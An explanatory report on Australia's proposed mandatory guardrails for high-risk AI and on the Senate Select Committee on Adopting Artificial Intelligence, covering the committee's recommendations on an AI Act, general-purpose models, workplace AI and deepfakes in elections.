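# Australia's Senate inquiry on adopting AI and the government's safe and responsible AI process

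## What had the Australian government proposed by September 2024?

Between June 2023 and September 2024, the Australian government worked towards binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in settings where a failure could do serious harm. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the department) ran this work under the name "safe and responsible AI". From March 2024, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence examined many of the same issues. The Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament, appoints temporary select committees of senators to inquire into one subject each. They take submissions, question witnesses and make recommendations, which do not bind the government.

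The two processes ran in this order:

- 1 June 2023: the department publishes a discussion paper and takes comments until 4 August.
- 17 January 2024: the government publishes its interim response to those comments.
- February 2024: the industry minister announces a temporary AI Expert Group, to serve until 30 June.
- 26 March 2024: the Senate establishes the committee.
- 5 September 2024: the department publishes a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails and, alongside it, a voluntary standard.
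- October 2024: the committee issues an interim report on AI and elections.
- November 2024: the committee issues its final report, with 13 recommendations.
- December 2025: the government's National AI Plan makes existing law the basis of its approach.
- 1 April 2026: the government answers the committee's two reports.

In a ministerial submission released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), officials say the government's consultation on AI regulation began in March 2022.

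### The discussion paper and the interim response

The discussion paper put 20 questions to the public about gaps in the rules then governing AI in Australia and what might fill them, according to Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023), a law firm's summary. It also included a possible draft of a three-tier risk framework, which Mondaq's *Calculated risk* sets out. Low-risk AI has limited, reversible or brief effects, medium-risk AI has ongoing effects that are hard to undo, and high-risk AI has systemic, irreversible or perpetual effects. HSF Kramer's *Momentum is building again for AI regulation in Australia* (2023) notes that the draft drew heavily on the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, and on a Canadian directive about automated decision-making.

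The department received 510 submissions, 447 of them public, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the committee's final report. About a fifth came from people writing in a personal capacity.

The central finding of the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) was that existing laws probably do not do enough to prevent harm from AI, and that more work was needed on how to respond after harm occurs. AI systems act at a speed and scale that can make some harms irreversible, which makes laws that apply only after someone has suffered a loss less effective. Submitters named at least ten bodies of law that might need updating or clarifying, including consumer, health, privacy and copyright law. They broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough, but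 disagreed on the remedy. Industry groups preferred amendments and guidance under existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act.

The government chose a risk-based approach, in which the requirements for an AI system increase with the harm it could do. Low-risk uses were to continue "largely unimpeded". The government undertook to "consider" mandatory guardrails and to consult further on their form, but it did not promise legislation.

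In the meantime, the government took some smaller steps. Industry minister Husic listed three in *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, his announcement of the response: a voluntary safety standard, work with industry on voluntary labelling and watermarking of AI-generated material, and an expert advisory group. This became the temporary AI Expert Group, whose members came from law, ethics and technology. According to Parliament of Australia, the minister asked it to consider how to define high risk, which guardrails to impose, and which legal mechanism to use. The proposals paper covers the same three subjects, after an opening part that argues for regulation.

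### What would count as high-risk AI

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), sets out two ways for AI to come under the guardrails. A system can qualify because of its known or foreseeable use. A general-purpose AI model, which people can use or adapt for many purposes, can qualify because of its capability, since nobody can foresee all its uses.

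For systems judged by their use, the department proposed six principles. An organisation would have to weigh the risk of:

- (a) unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations. The department included treaties because Australia has no federal charter of rights;
- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety. The department's example is an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who then received too little treatment;
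- (c) adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the loss of access to housing or finance;
- (d) harm to groups of people or to the collective rights of cultural groups, including First Nations people;
- (e) harm to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law, for instance through faked recordings of election candidates;
- (f) the severity and extent of the harms in (a) to (e).

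Almost any software that deals with people carries some risk under (a) to (e), so whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on principle (f), which covers how severe, likely and widespread the harm would be. The department gave no numbers or weights for judging this. It also suggested considering how effectively any measures reduce the risk, which would seem to let an organisation rely on its own precautions when deciding whether the guardrails apply to it.

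The European Union and Canada had instead drawn up lists of high-risk areas such as employment, biometrics and law enforcement. A list is easier to apply, but it can catch harmless uses within a listed area, and it goes out of date as the technology changes. The department leaned towards principles and asked whether people would prefer a list. It also asked which uses, if any, the government should ban outright, and proposed to treat defence and national security separately.

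The proposals paper is less settled on general-purpose models. The department describes this category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" models. A few pages later, it proposes applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models because, it says, they all pose unforeseeable risks. But in its consultation questions, it asks whether the guardrails should cover all such models and how to identify the high-risk ones. The two scopes differ considerably because the proposed definition, adapted from a Canadian bill, is based only on versatility and therefore includes small models as well as the most powerful ones.

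The department asked about drawing a narrower line by computing power, with thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 "FLOPS". A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The department's glossary defines FLOPS as operations per second, a measure of computer speed, but the thresholds make sense only as the total number of operations used to train a model, which is how the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. A machine that sustained 10^18 operations per second would need about 116 days to reach 10^25 and more than three years to reach 10^26, so choosing the higher threshold could exempt many large models. Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the department offered alternatives, including the six principles and advice from a scientific panel.

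### The ten guardrails

The guardrails would fall on developers, who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications, and on deployers, who use or supply an AI system to provide a product or service. The department drew them up in consultation with the AI Expert Group. In outline, organisations would have to:

1. Set up and publish an accountability process, with clear roles, staff training and a strategy for complying with the law.
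2. Run a risk management process that identifies harms before the system goes into use and continues afterwards. Some risks may be severe enough that the organisation ought to reconsider deploying the system.
3. Protect the system and govern its data. Training data must be lawful, representative and fit for purpose, and organisations must disclose where it came from.
4. Test the system against measurable criteria before release and monitor it afterwards. Developers of general-purpose models must also probe them for dangerous capabilities.
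5. Make human oversight possible. Where a person cannot follow the system in real time, someone must be able to review its output later and reverse a decision.
6. Tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI system, and use best efforts to make AI-generated content detectable.
7. Give people whom the system harms an internal route to complain or contest the outcome.
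8. Share information along the supply chain. Developers explain a system's data, limits and risks to deployers, who report incidents back.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities must disclose the training run to the government.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the organisation has met the other guardrails, before the system goes on the market, and repeat it periodically.

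Nearly all of these duties concern process, and none sets a maximum error rate or a limit on bias. The department left such limits to technical standards and the context of each system. That makes the conformity assessment important, but the department did not decide whether the developer, a third party or a government body would carry it out. A developer's own certificate is weaker evidence than one from a regulator, though the department doubted that there would be enough qualified assessors in the short term.

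### The voluntary standard

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) also has ten guardrails, and the first nine have the same headline wording as those in the mandatory list. The tenth asks organisations to engage their stakeholders and evaluate their needs, with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness, where the mandatory list has a conformity assessment. The department expected the voluntary steps on records, transparency and testing to prepare companies for formal assessment later.

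In the proposals paper, the department calls stakeholder engagement critical to making the mandatory guardrails work, but does not make it a guardrail. The Human Technology Institute (2024), a research body at the University of Technology Sydney, asked for it to be added to the mandatory list, along with a duty to plan for the safe decommissioning of AI systems.

The two documents also apply to different groups. The mandatory guardrails would bind only developers and deployers of high-risk AI. The voluntary standard is for every organisation in the AI supply chain, whatever the level of risk, but its first version concentrates on deployers because most Australian businesses that use AI are deployers. It includes procurement advice so that a company buying an AI product can write the guardrails into its contract with the supplier. The standard creates no new legal duties, even where it uses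 the word "must".

The government published the voluntary standard on the same day as its proposals for legislation because legislation would take time, and companies had said they could not navigate the many existing AI principles and frameworks. The department wanted one consistent practice that would also show businesses what future legislation might look like. At the launch, in remarks published by Scimex, the minister, Ed Husic, also gave a commercial reason, saying that more people needed to use AI and that the government had to build trust for that to happen. A voluntary standard could not on its own close the gap the government had found in January, since submitters had already judged voluntary commitments too weak. It made more sense as a way for businesses to prepare for the law, but it lost that role when the government changed course. In October 2025 the department replaced it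 with simpler guidance.

### A job-screening tool under the scheme

Suppose a large retailer buys a tool that reads job applications and decides which candidates are suitable. Principle (a) applies because the tool could discriminate by sex or race. The proposals paper cites a real example, Amazon's abandoned hiring program, which favoured men over women. Principle (c) applies because losing the chance of a job affects a person significantly, principle (d) because a biased tool disadvantages whole groups, and principle (f) because a retailer that screens thousands of applicants repeats any error thousands of times. The department therefore classes as high-risk an automated CV scanner that determines a person's suitability for a job. Software that pre-fills payroll data from existing attendance records is unlikely to be high-risk.

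A tool that only ranks applications for a human recruiter is harder to classify. The department's example concerns a system that makes the determination itself, but the voluntary standard describes a tool that prioritises applicants for interview as having far greater potential for harm than, say, a stock-reordering algorithm, and recruiters may seldom look below the top of a ranked list. The retailer and its supplier would have to decide for themselves how to classify the tool.

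If the tool is high-risk, the developer does most of the technical work. It must trace and assess the training data, which matters here because records of past hiring can reflect prejudice. It must test the tool on suitable measures, which might include comparing results for men and women. It must also build the tool so that a recruiter can understand and override its output. Before the retailer starts using the tool, the developer must explain its limits to the retailer, keep technical records and complete a conformity assessment.

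As the tool's user, the retailer must publish who is responsible for overseeing it, follow the developer's instructions, watch for new risks and train recruiters to interpret the results. It must also tell applicants that AI played a part in the decision and give them a way to complain. If the tool begins to reject suitable candidates from one suburb or age group, the retailer must tell the developer. If the retailer retrains the tool on its own personnel files in a way that affects compliance, the tool may need a new conformity assessment. At some point such changes would make the retailer a developer, with a developer's duties, and the department asked for views on where that point should be.

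### The risk of sorting systems wrongly

All of this depends on the tool being put in the right category. A scheme with one threshold and one set of guardrails can burden harmless systems and miss dangerous ones, and submitters had raised both problems. The interim response records that some warned in 2023 that broad categories capture context-specific risks badly and that organisations which assess themselves will underestimate their risk. The following year, the industry was concerned about overreach. In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High Risk AI Settings* (2024), the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) asked for a whitelist of beneficial uses and gave cybersecurity software as an example of what should not be classed as high-risk.

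The department's proposals paper gives a fair answer to concerns about over-regulation. It says the guardrails need tailoring to each system's risk profile and each organisation's role in the supply chain, so that a retailer would not have to test a model it cannot inspect. It also raises the possibility of lighter record-keeping for small firms and of exemptions like those in the EU's AI Act, which excuse AI that performs a narrow procedural task.

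The proposal addresses the risk of under-regulation less fully. Organisations would apply the six principles to themselves, and the guardrails on records and conformity assessment, which allow outside scrutiny, would take effect only after an organisation had classed its system as high-risk. A company that wrongly decided its hiring tool was low-risk would not keep those records or seek a certificate. A regulator could still catch the mistake if the form of the law gave it that power.

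### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department saw two main weaknesses in existing law. Many statutes place duties on businesses that use AI rather than on those that build it, and most apply after harm has occurred. Powers and penalties also vary by sector. The department set out three possible remedies and asked for views without choosing among them.

Under Option 1, the government would write the guardrails into existing laws, one at a time. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, a firm that works in a single sector would face less duplication, and the government could learn as it went. But agencies might define the same terms differently, and some regulators might lack the money, skill or inclination to act. Duties could apply before a product reaches the market only where a sector's law already allows this, as the law on medical products does. The department expected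 this option to be slower, to leave gaps between sectors and to need strong central coordination.

Option 2 would put the definitions, the threshold and the guardrails into a single framework Act. Its provisions would take effect only when parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then enforce them with their existing powers and penalties. Terms would be consistent across the economy, which would help companies that answer to several regulators and make loopholes harder to exploit. But the framework would apply only through the laws that referred to it, so developers could still escape regulation. Enforcement could also still differ between sectors, and many agencies would have to change their laws at about the same time.

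Option 3, which the committee later chose, was a new AI Act for the whole economy. It would impose the guardrails directly on developers as well as deployers, and an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce them. The department said this option would provide the most consistent rules and enforcement, align better with the EU and Canada, and let expertise on AI build up in one place. But a new Act could duplicate existing duties and complicate relations between regulators, and setting up the regulator would take time and money. To limit the overlap, the department suggested that a sector's own law should prevail wherever it already met the Act's standard.

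For the hiring tool, the choice among the three options would matter more to the software company than to the retailer. Discrimination and privacy law already applied to the retailer, and any of the options could add to its duties. Under Options 1 and 2, the software company would have to test its product before sale only if an existing law could apply to the company. Option 3 would impose that duty directly.

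## What did the committee accept and change in the guardrails plan?

The committee accepted the department's plan to place binding duties on high-risk AI and took a position on three matters the department had left open. Its *Final report* (Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, 2024) makes 13 recommendations. The first three are for a new AI Act, a definition of high risk that combines principles with a list of examples, and the inclusion of general-purpose models on that list.

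### How the inquiry began

The opposition proposed an inquiry first. On 18 March 2024 James McGrath, a senator from the Coalition (the alliance of the Liberal and National parties), moved to set up a joint committee of both houses of parliament on the opportunities and risks of AI. The governing Labor Party and the Greens voted the motion down, and McGrath accused them in a press release of sticking "their head in a bucket of sand". David Pocock, an independent senator, abstained, according to his *Voting Record* (2024).

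Eight days later Labor, the Greens and Pocock proposed a committee made up only of senators. McGrath tried to add national security to its terms of reference and reserve the deputy chair for the opposition. According to Senate Hansard (2024), the official record of debates, the Senate rejected his amendment by 31 votes to 28, then set up the committee by 33 votes to 26, with the Coalition against. McGrath complained that he had negotiated his own motion with Labor to keep party politics out of the subject. Neither Labor nor the Greens said in that day's debate why they preferred their version. The Coalition eventually got a joint committee in 2026, when the government backed its proposal for one, according to the Liberal Party of Australia's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*.

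The 2024 committee had six seats. Tony Sheldon (Labor) became chair and David Shoebridge (Greens) deputy chair on 28 March (Senate Committee Office, 2024). McGrath and Linda Reynolds sat for the Coalition, and Pocock held the seat for minor parties and independents. Fatima Payman held the second Labor seat until Lisa Darmanin replaced her on 4 July (Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, *Members*). The chair had a casting vote, so Labor needed only one other senator's vote to carry a recommendation.

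### How the two processes fed each other

The committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings, according to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Introduction and background* (2024). Five hearings took place before the department published its proposals paper on 5 September, and the sixth was six days after. Most witnesses therefore spoke about regulation in general and could not comment on the ten guardrails or the three legal options. The Senate extended the committee's reporting deadline from 19 September to 26 November so that it could consider AI's effect on the United States election. The extension also gave the committee time to study the proposals paper and some of the responses.

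The department's proposals paper cites submissions that the Department of Home Affairs and the Australian Electoral Commission had made to the committee. The committee in turn drew much of its chapter on regulation from the department's discussion paper, interim response and proposals paper. For instance, its lists of the advantages and limitations of risk-based regulation come from the interim response. The two bodies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

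The chapter also mistakenly states that the National Artificial Intelligence Centre "is developing" the voluntary standard, which the government had published more than two months before the committee reported. The passage seems to rest on a submission the department made before the standard was finished. Later in the chapter, the committee counts the standard among the policies Australia has already implemented.

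### Agreement on the need to regulate

The committee endorsed the department's starting point. It noted the government's finding that existing law does not deal adequately with the risks of AI. It also reported broad support for a risk-based approach, which would let low-risk uses go ahead without undue burden.

Some witnesses had more faith in existing law. Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay told the committee that discrimination law already applies to new technology, according to the Parliament of Australia chapter. She wanted the government to use and adapt such laws first, then regulate any remaining gaps. The committee contrasted her view with the gaps described in the proposals paper: many laws assume that a human being acts or decides, and a person's chance of redress can depend on how transparent the AI model is. Both positions can be right, because the law may forbid an employer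 to discriminate through software, but a rejected applicant who cannot find out how the software scored them will struggle to prove discrimination.

In additional comments for the Australian Greens, Shoebridge objected to the focus on high risk. He argued that this focus meant the committee had not adequately considered mainstream uses of AI, many of them positive but none without risk. He asked the government to begin consulting on a national AI strategy. His objection has some force, because an Act confined to high-risk uses would leave everyday ones to general law and a voluntary standard. But a strategy would not impose duties on anyone either, and Shoebridge did not say which rules the mainstream uses needed.

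The committee said little about the guardrails. The department had not decided who should carry out conformity assessments, and the committee heard several relevant proposals. The Kingston AI Group, for example, wanted a central audit body that could keep up with new models, instead of a fixed set of legal requirements. The committee did not specify who should do the assessments in any of its 13 recommendations. In his own comments, Pocock asked the government to fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget.

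### Why the committee wanted an AI Act

In Recommendation 1, the committee called for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation", in line with Option 3. It rejected Option 1, which would write the guardrails into existing laws one at a time. It thought the threats from high-risk AI were too broad for that method, and it agreed with the department that separate amendments would make regulation more inconsistent. The committee said support for adapting existing laws came particularly from the large technology companies that develop general-purpose models.

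The committee was more sympathetic to Option 2, a framework Act that would work through amendments to other laws. It said some existing laws would need changing in any case, including those on industrial relations, workplace safety and elections. But without a single scheme for the whole economy, parliament might reform some areas and neglect others, so that certain rights "fall through the cracks". It might also have to revise many separate laws each time the technology changed. A new AI Act would avoid both problems and still allow targeted amendments to other laws.

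These arguments are stronger against Option 1 than against Option 2, because Option 2 would also give the economy one set of definitions and guardrails. The department had a better argument against Option 2, that a framework law would apply to developers only where another law already did. The committee did not use this argument, although its complaints about technology companies gave it good reason to.

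The committee conceded that a new Act could duplicate existing duties and said that whoever implemented it should keep duplication to a minimum, but did not explain how. The department had suggested that a sector's own law should prevail where it was adequate. A bank or a hospital would want to see that rule in the legislation before deciding whether Option 3 was simpler than its existing obligations.

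The Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed with the recommendation, but their *Dissenting report* called an AI Act a "last resort" rather than rejecting it outright. They wanted the government to amend existing laws first and pass separate legislation only for gaps that amendments could not fill. They argued that an AI Act would "invariably" reduce private-sector productivity at a time when Australia's productivity was hardly growing, but they did not estimate by how much. They cited the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute of Australia and the Digital Industry Group, all of which had asked the government to look to existing rules first.

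In their dissent, McGrath and Reynolds also condemned the government for doing "absolutely nothing" about AI in the two years since the release of ChatGPT, yet they preferred amending existing laws one by one, the option the department expected to take longest. Their criticism was exaggerated, since the government had published a voluntary standard and detailed proposals, though it had not introduced a bill to impose the guardrails.

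Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, supported all the chair's recommendations but thought the committee too slow. Recommendation 1 has no deadline, and he asked the government to prioritise legislation on mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period. He was writing as the last sitting week of 2024 began, and he pointed out that it might be the last of the parliamentary term. His timetable was ambitious, because the government had closed its consultation only in early October and had not yet chosen among the three options.

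### Would an AI Act have matched other countries' laws?

The committee also argued that an AI Act would fit with the "approaches or intended approaches" of the EU, Canada, the UK and the United States, including Colorado. This was its weakest reason, because the EU was the only one of these with a general AI law in force when the committee reported. Canada's bill was still before its House of Commons, and Colorado's law had passed but not yet taken effect. The US federal government had an executive order that relied mainly on guidelines and standards. The UK worked through existing regulators and voluntary measures, which is closer to Option 1, although its new government had announced in July 2024 that it would introduce an AI bill.

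Most of these plans then stalled or shrank. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended, and President Trump revoked the US executive order the same month. In August 2025 Colorado postponed the start of its law to June 2026. In November the European Commission proposed delaying the EU Act's main duties for high-risk systems, and by the end of the year the UK government had still not introduced its bill. South Korea, which was not among the committee's examples, did pass a general AI law in December 2024.

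By December 2025, when the Australian government decided to rely on existing law, an AI Act would have brought Australia closer to the EU and further from most of the other places the committee had named. This matters because the Australian Institute of Company Directors had reminded the committee of the Productivity Commission's advice against rules stricter than those overseas. Recommendation 1 is better supported by the domestic argument that existing laws leave gaps and apply unevenly, which does not depend on what other countries do.

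### Principles with a list of examples

Recommendation 2 combines the principles the department favoured with the list it had asked about. The Act would use principles to define what counts as high-risk and would also name some high-risk uses. The list would not be exhaustive, so a use missing from it could still be high-risk. The committee reasoned that a list alone would miss some dangerous uses, especially as the technology changed, and that principles alone would leave people uncertain. It noted that the Law Council and the Tech Council, an industry body, had supported this combination.

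McGrath and Reynolds called the list redundant, arguing that sufficiently robust principles would already capture every use anyone might list. This is logically correct, but it assumes that everyone who applies the principles will reach the same answer. Companies that classify their own systems have an interest in rating them low-risk.

A list of high-risk uses could settle whether the hiring tool is high-risk when it only ranks applications, which is otherwise unclear. The EU's AI Act treats such tools as high-risk, as Universities Australia told the committee. If an Australian Act listed them too, the retailer and its supplier would know the tool's status before they signed a contract, and a regulator could ask for records without first arguing about severity.

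The committee left much of the detail open, and the Coalition senators fairly complained that it had not examined the recommendation in depth. The committee did not specify who would update the list, or whether a company could get an exemption by showing that its version of a listed use was harmless. Without such an exemption, the list would cover harmless uses as well as dangerous ones.

### The technology companies' evidence

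The committee spent a significant amount of its time on general-purpose models, and Amazon, Google and Meta all appeared before it. Senators pressed them on the data they used for training. All three said that they used publicly available information, and that a website's owner could opt out through robots.txt, a file that asks automated collectors to stay away. They were less forthcoming about data from their own customers:

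- **Amazon** confirmed that it had used a "limited number of voice recordings" from Alexa devices in people's homes. It would not say whether it trained its model on material from Prime Video, Kindle or Audible.
- **Google** said that by default it did not train on customers' data from Google Cloud and Workspace. The committee then sent it a list of 28 products and asked which had supplied user data for training. Google replied that it trained only on publicly available data.
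- **Meta** confirmed that it had trained on Facebook and Instagram posts dating back to 2007, if their privacy setting was "public". It did not say whether it used private messages from Messenger and WhatsApp, or photos of children that adults had posted.

When the committee asked whether someone who posted in 2007 could have knowingly consented to this, Meta's director of global privacy policy replied, "I can't speak to what people did or did not know." The companies referred senators to their privacy policies. The committee cited a study that found the average Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they encounter.

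The committee accused the companies of evading its questions. Some of their answers were direct, and Meta made an important admission about public posts. But the gaps in their answers mostly concerned private or licensed material, which outsiders have few ways to check. In May 2024 Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index found that developers were most secretive about their data. The index, which scores models on 100 indicators, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 49 points, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41.

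Senators across party lines criticised the technology companies but disagreed about the remedy. McGrath and Reynolds called the companies' responses "very unclear", and Pocock wrote that multinational technology companies treat governments with "continued disdain".

### General-purpose models as high-risk

In Recommendation 3, the committee proposed putting general-purpose models, such as large language models, on the list of high-risk uses. The department wanted to regulate these models because nobody can foresee all their uses. The committee touched on this when it mentioned their many possible applications, but most of its reasons concerned the companies' secrecy, market power, record of resisting regulation, use of copyrighted and personal material without consent, and conduct before the committee.

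The guardrails would address some of these complaints better than others. Developers would have to disclose where their training data came from, which would directly address the secrecy. But testing would not reduce a company's market power, and whether a developer must pay for a book it trained on is a question for copyright law. The committee's reasons also fit some developers badly. If a university released a small language model and published all its training data, it would have done none of the things the committee objected to, yet its model would still be classed as high-risk. The department's reason applies to that model as well as to Google's, since people could use either in unforeseen ways.

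Recommendation 3 also has a drafting problem, because it places a kind of model on a list of uses. Suppose a plumbing firm uses a language model to draft routine emails confirming appointments. Under the department's six principles, this use would not be high-risk, because the worst likely outcome is a wrong time or an odd sentence. But if "large language models" is on the list of high-risk uses, the firm appears to be making a high-risk use of AI. It might then have to publish an accountability process, keep compliance records and tell its customers that AI was involved.

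The committee probably did not intend this. Its reasons refer to holding "these developers" to higher standards, which suggests duties for the company that trained the model, not every business that uses it. Parliament could achieve that by regulating general-purpose models as a separate category, as the department had proposed, and judging the plumber's emails as a use of such a model. The developer would test the model and disclose information about it, and the plumber would carry on as before. This would also partly address Shoebridge's complaint, because many mainstream products run on models that the guardrails would then cover.

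The recommendation also sets no minimum amount of training computation, an idea the department had raised. The committee defines general-purpose AI as systems with a wide range of possible uses. One of its examples is Chinchilla, a language model that the company DeepMind trained in 2022. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly a seventeenth of the lower threshold the department had consulted on, 10^25. Another example, AlphaStar, is hardly general-purpose, because it only plays the computer game StarCraft II.

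The committee could have limited Recommendation 3 to "frontier" models, which it separately defines as general-purpose systems whose capabilities could severely threaten public safety, for instance by helping someone design chemical weapons. But someone would then have had to test models to find out which qualified.

McGrath and Reynolds repeated that robust principles would make any list unnecessary. That argument is less convincing here than it was for Recommendation 2, because the six principles are based on how severe and widespread the harm from a particular use would be, and a general-purpose model has no particular use. Without a separate rule for such models, the law could not apply to them until someone put them to a high-risk use.

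Some of the companies had opposed the idea in their submissions on the proposals paper, partly because they considered compliance burdensome. The committee replied that firms with the resources to develop these models have the resources to comply. This is a reasonable answer for Amazon, Google and Meta but a poor one for smaller firms, because the department's definition of a developer includes anyone who adapts a model. A start-up with five employees that retrains a free language model on Australian legal documents would count as a developer. Recommendation 3 does not settle when a company that modifies a system takes on a developer's duties, though it makes the question more important.

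## Where did the committee go beyond the department's process?

The last ten recommendations of the final report cover subjects that the guardrails plan touched on lightly or that the government had given to someone else. Of these subjects, work was the closest to the plan, followed by elections, because the department had used examples from both to explain high-risk AI. The Attorney-General's Department was responsible for automated government decisions and copyright. In recommendations 4 and 13, which are industry policy, the committee asked for more support for Australian AI capability and a coordinated approach to AI infrastructure.

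### Work

The department's six principles would already have made many workplace systems high-risk. Besides the CV scanner, the department's examples included a rostering system that ignores an employee's caring duties and a system that evaluates workers' performance. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence objected to the department's low-risk example, software that pre-fills payroll data, in *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, a chapter of its final report. It argued that payroll errors could seriously harm employees, who have less bargaining power than their employer and know less about how the software affects them. In Recommendation 5, the committee therefore asked that the definition of high-risk AI clearly include AI "that impacts on the rights of people at work", whether the law defines high-risk AI by principles or by a list.

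Recommendation 5 would remove the department's test of severity for workplace systems. An employee can usually see a payroll error on the next payslip, and the employer can correct it, but a rejected job applicant may never learn what went wrong. The recommendation would treat both payroll and hiring systems as high-risk, so a café whose payroll software used AI might have to meet the same guardrails as a retailer that uses AI to screen thousands of applicants.

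Most of the evidence about harm to workers concerned rostering and surveillance. The union for shop workers said that rostering apps bypassed consultation and left casual staff constantly checking their phones for shifts. Victorian Trades Hall Council, a union body, described employers logging keystrokes, monitoring email and tracking output in real time. The committee also cited a €32 million fine that the French data protection authority imposed on Amazon for "excessively intrusive" surveillance of warehouse workers. Amazon replied that it did not use that technology in Australia. The committee gave no figure for how many Australian workplaces use such systems, so its evidence is stronger on whether the problem exists than on how widespread it is.

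McGrath and Reynolds opposed Recommendation 5 because of the cost to business. They wrote that not all uses of AI by "people at work" need to count as high-risk, and they cited a Microsoft executive's forecast that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to $115 billion a year to the economy. But the recommendation covers AI that affects workers' rights, not every AI tool workers use. It would not cover an accountant asking a chatbot to tidy a spreadsheet. The forecast is an estimate of what AI as a whole might contribute, not of what this rule would cost. The two senators still had reason to worry that the recommendation was too broad, given what the committee said about payroll.

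Recommendation 6 would extend work health and safety law to the risks of AI. That law requires employers to identify and minimise risks and to consult their workers, who may stop work if they face a serious and imminent danger. Unions, the Human Rights Law Centre and two Australian technology companies, Trellis Data and Quintessence Labs, supported the idea. It is attractive partly because these duties would not depend on anyone first classing a system as high-risk, and partly because they include consultation, which the department had left off its mandatory list. Nicholas Davis of the Human Technology Institute told the committee that workers in nursing, retail and the public service were "invisible bystanders" when employers adopted AI.

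The Australian Council of Trade Unions offered data on the benefits of consultation. Among workplaces that had adopted AI, those with union representation, works councils or safety structures reported a lower probability of hazards such as heavy loads and fumes. This is a correlation, and these workplaces may have been safer before they adopted AI. Recommendation 6 also could not replace the guardrails, because safety law does not cover every harm from AI. For example, a hiring tool that rejects qualified women treats them unfairly but seldom endangers their health.

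McGrath and Reynolds supported Recommendation 6 provided it covered only "legitimate" risks to health and safety, and they rejected the Trades Hall Council's description of keystroke and email monitoring as dehumanising. They also supported Recommendation 7, which asks the government to consult workers, employers and their organisations about further regulation. But they did not want the government to make businesses consult employees about how the businesses innovate with AI. This is hard to reconcile with their support for Recommendation 6, because consultation is part of the framework they agreed to extend.

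The committee did not adopt the Trades Hall Council's proposal for a total ban on using AI to hire, fire, discipline or promote workers. It said it had run out of time to examine job losses, retraining and new rights against surveillance in enough detail, and left them to an inquiry already under way in the House of Representatives. That inquiry later proposed a code of practice on the safety risks of workplace AI, according to Information Age's *Using AI to hire workers is high risk*.

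### Elections

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Interim report* (2024) makes five recommendations, numbered separately from those in the final report. The third is that any law restricting AI-generated political material should complement the guardrails, the government's misinformation bill and its planned rules on truth in political advertising. The fourth is that the guardrails should also apply to AI systems used "in an electoral or political setting". The department had already named faked recordings of candidates as an example of harm to society, so the fourth recommendation mostly confirms the department's plan.

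However, the guardrails would not have dealt with the main danger. In *Impacts of AI on democracy*, a chapter of the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's interim report, Electoral Commissioner Tom Rogers describes automated phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people to skip the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. People who make such recordings, perhaps anonymously or from abroad, would not submit to a conformity assessment. The guardrails could still apply to the company that supplied the tool, for instance by requiring it to make the tool's output detectable, but this would depend on how the law treated general-purpose models.

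Electoral law had a gap here too. Political material must include the name of whoever authorised it, and it must not be likely to mislead people about how to cast their vote. A fake video of a party leader announcing an unpopular policy would break neither rule if it carried the right authorisation. Rogers did not want the Australian Electoral Commission to judge the truth of political claims, because he said doing so carried "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality".

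The committee considered a ban like South Korea's, which outlawed deepfakes in election campaigning for 90 days before the April 2024 vote. Officials there found 388 violations. But the committee thought there was probably too little time to design an Australian ban before the next election. It wanted cross-party support, protection for satire and clarity about who would enforce the law, and it noted that the Constitution implies a freedom of political communication. Its first recommendation was instead to introduce voluntary codes on watermarking and labelling AI-generated content before that election, although it doubted they would ultimately be effective enough. Its second was to review stricter rules and then legislate before the election of the 49th Parliament, the one after the election due in 2025. Its fifth was to improve public education about AI.

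The Australian Greens complained that none of this would deal with the problem in time for the 2025 election. They had proposed a temporary ban on deepfake videos of candidates from the formal start of the election until the day after the vote, with exemptions for satire and news reporting. South Korea had passed its law less than four months before polling day, which suggests the timetable was difficult but possible. But the Greens' ban was too narrow because it covered only videos, while the Biden calls and a faked recording of a Slovak party leader in 2023 were audio.

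Pocock wanted something much broader, a ban on AI in electoral matter, to take effect before the next election. He proposed adding it to a government bill on electoral communications.

The Coalition senators' position changed between the two reports. In October McGrath and Reynolds strongly opposed the third recommendation because they objected to any official judgement of truth in politics. They reserved their position on the first and fourth until after the United States election. By November they supported applying the guardrails to elections and opposed the voluntary codes. They noted the committee's finding that AI did not appear to have significantly affected the American result, and concluded that AI was unlikely to be an imminent risk to Australian democracy.

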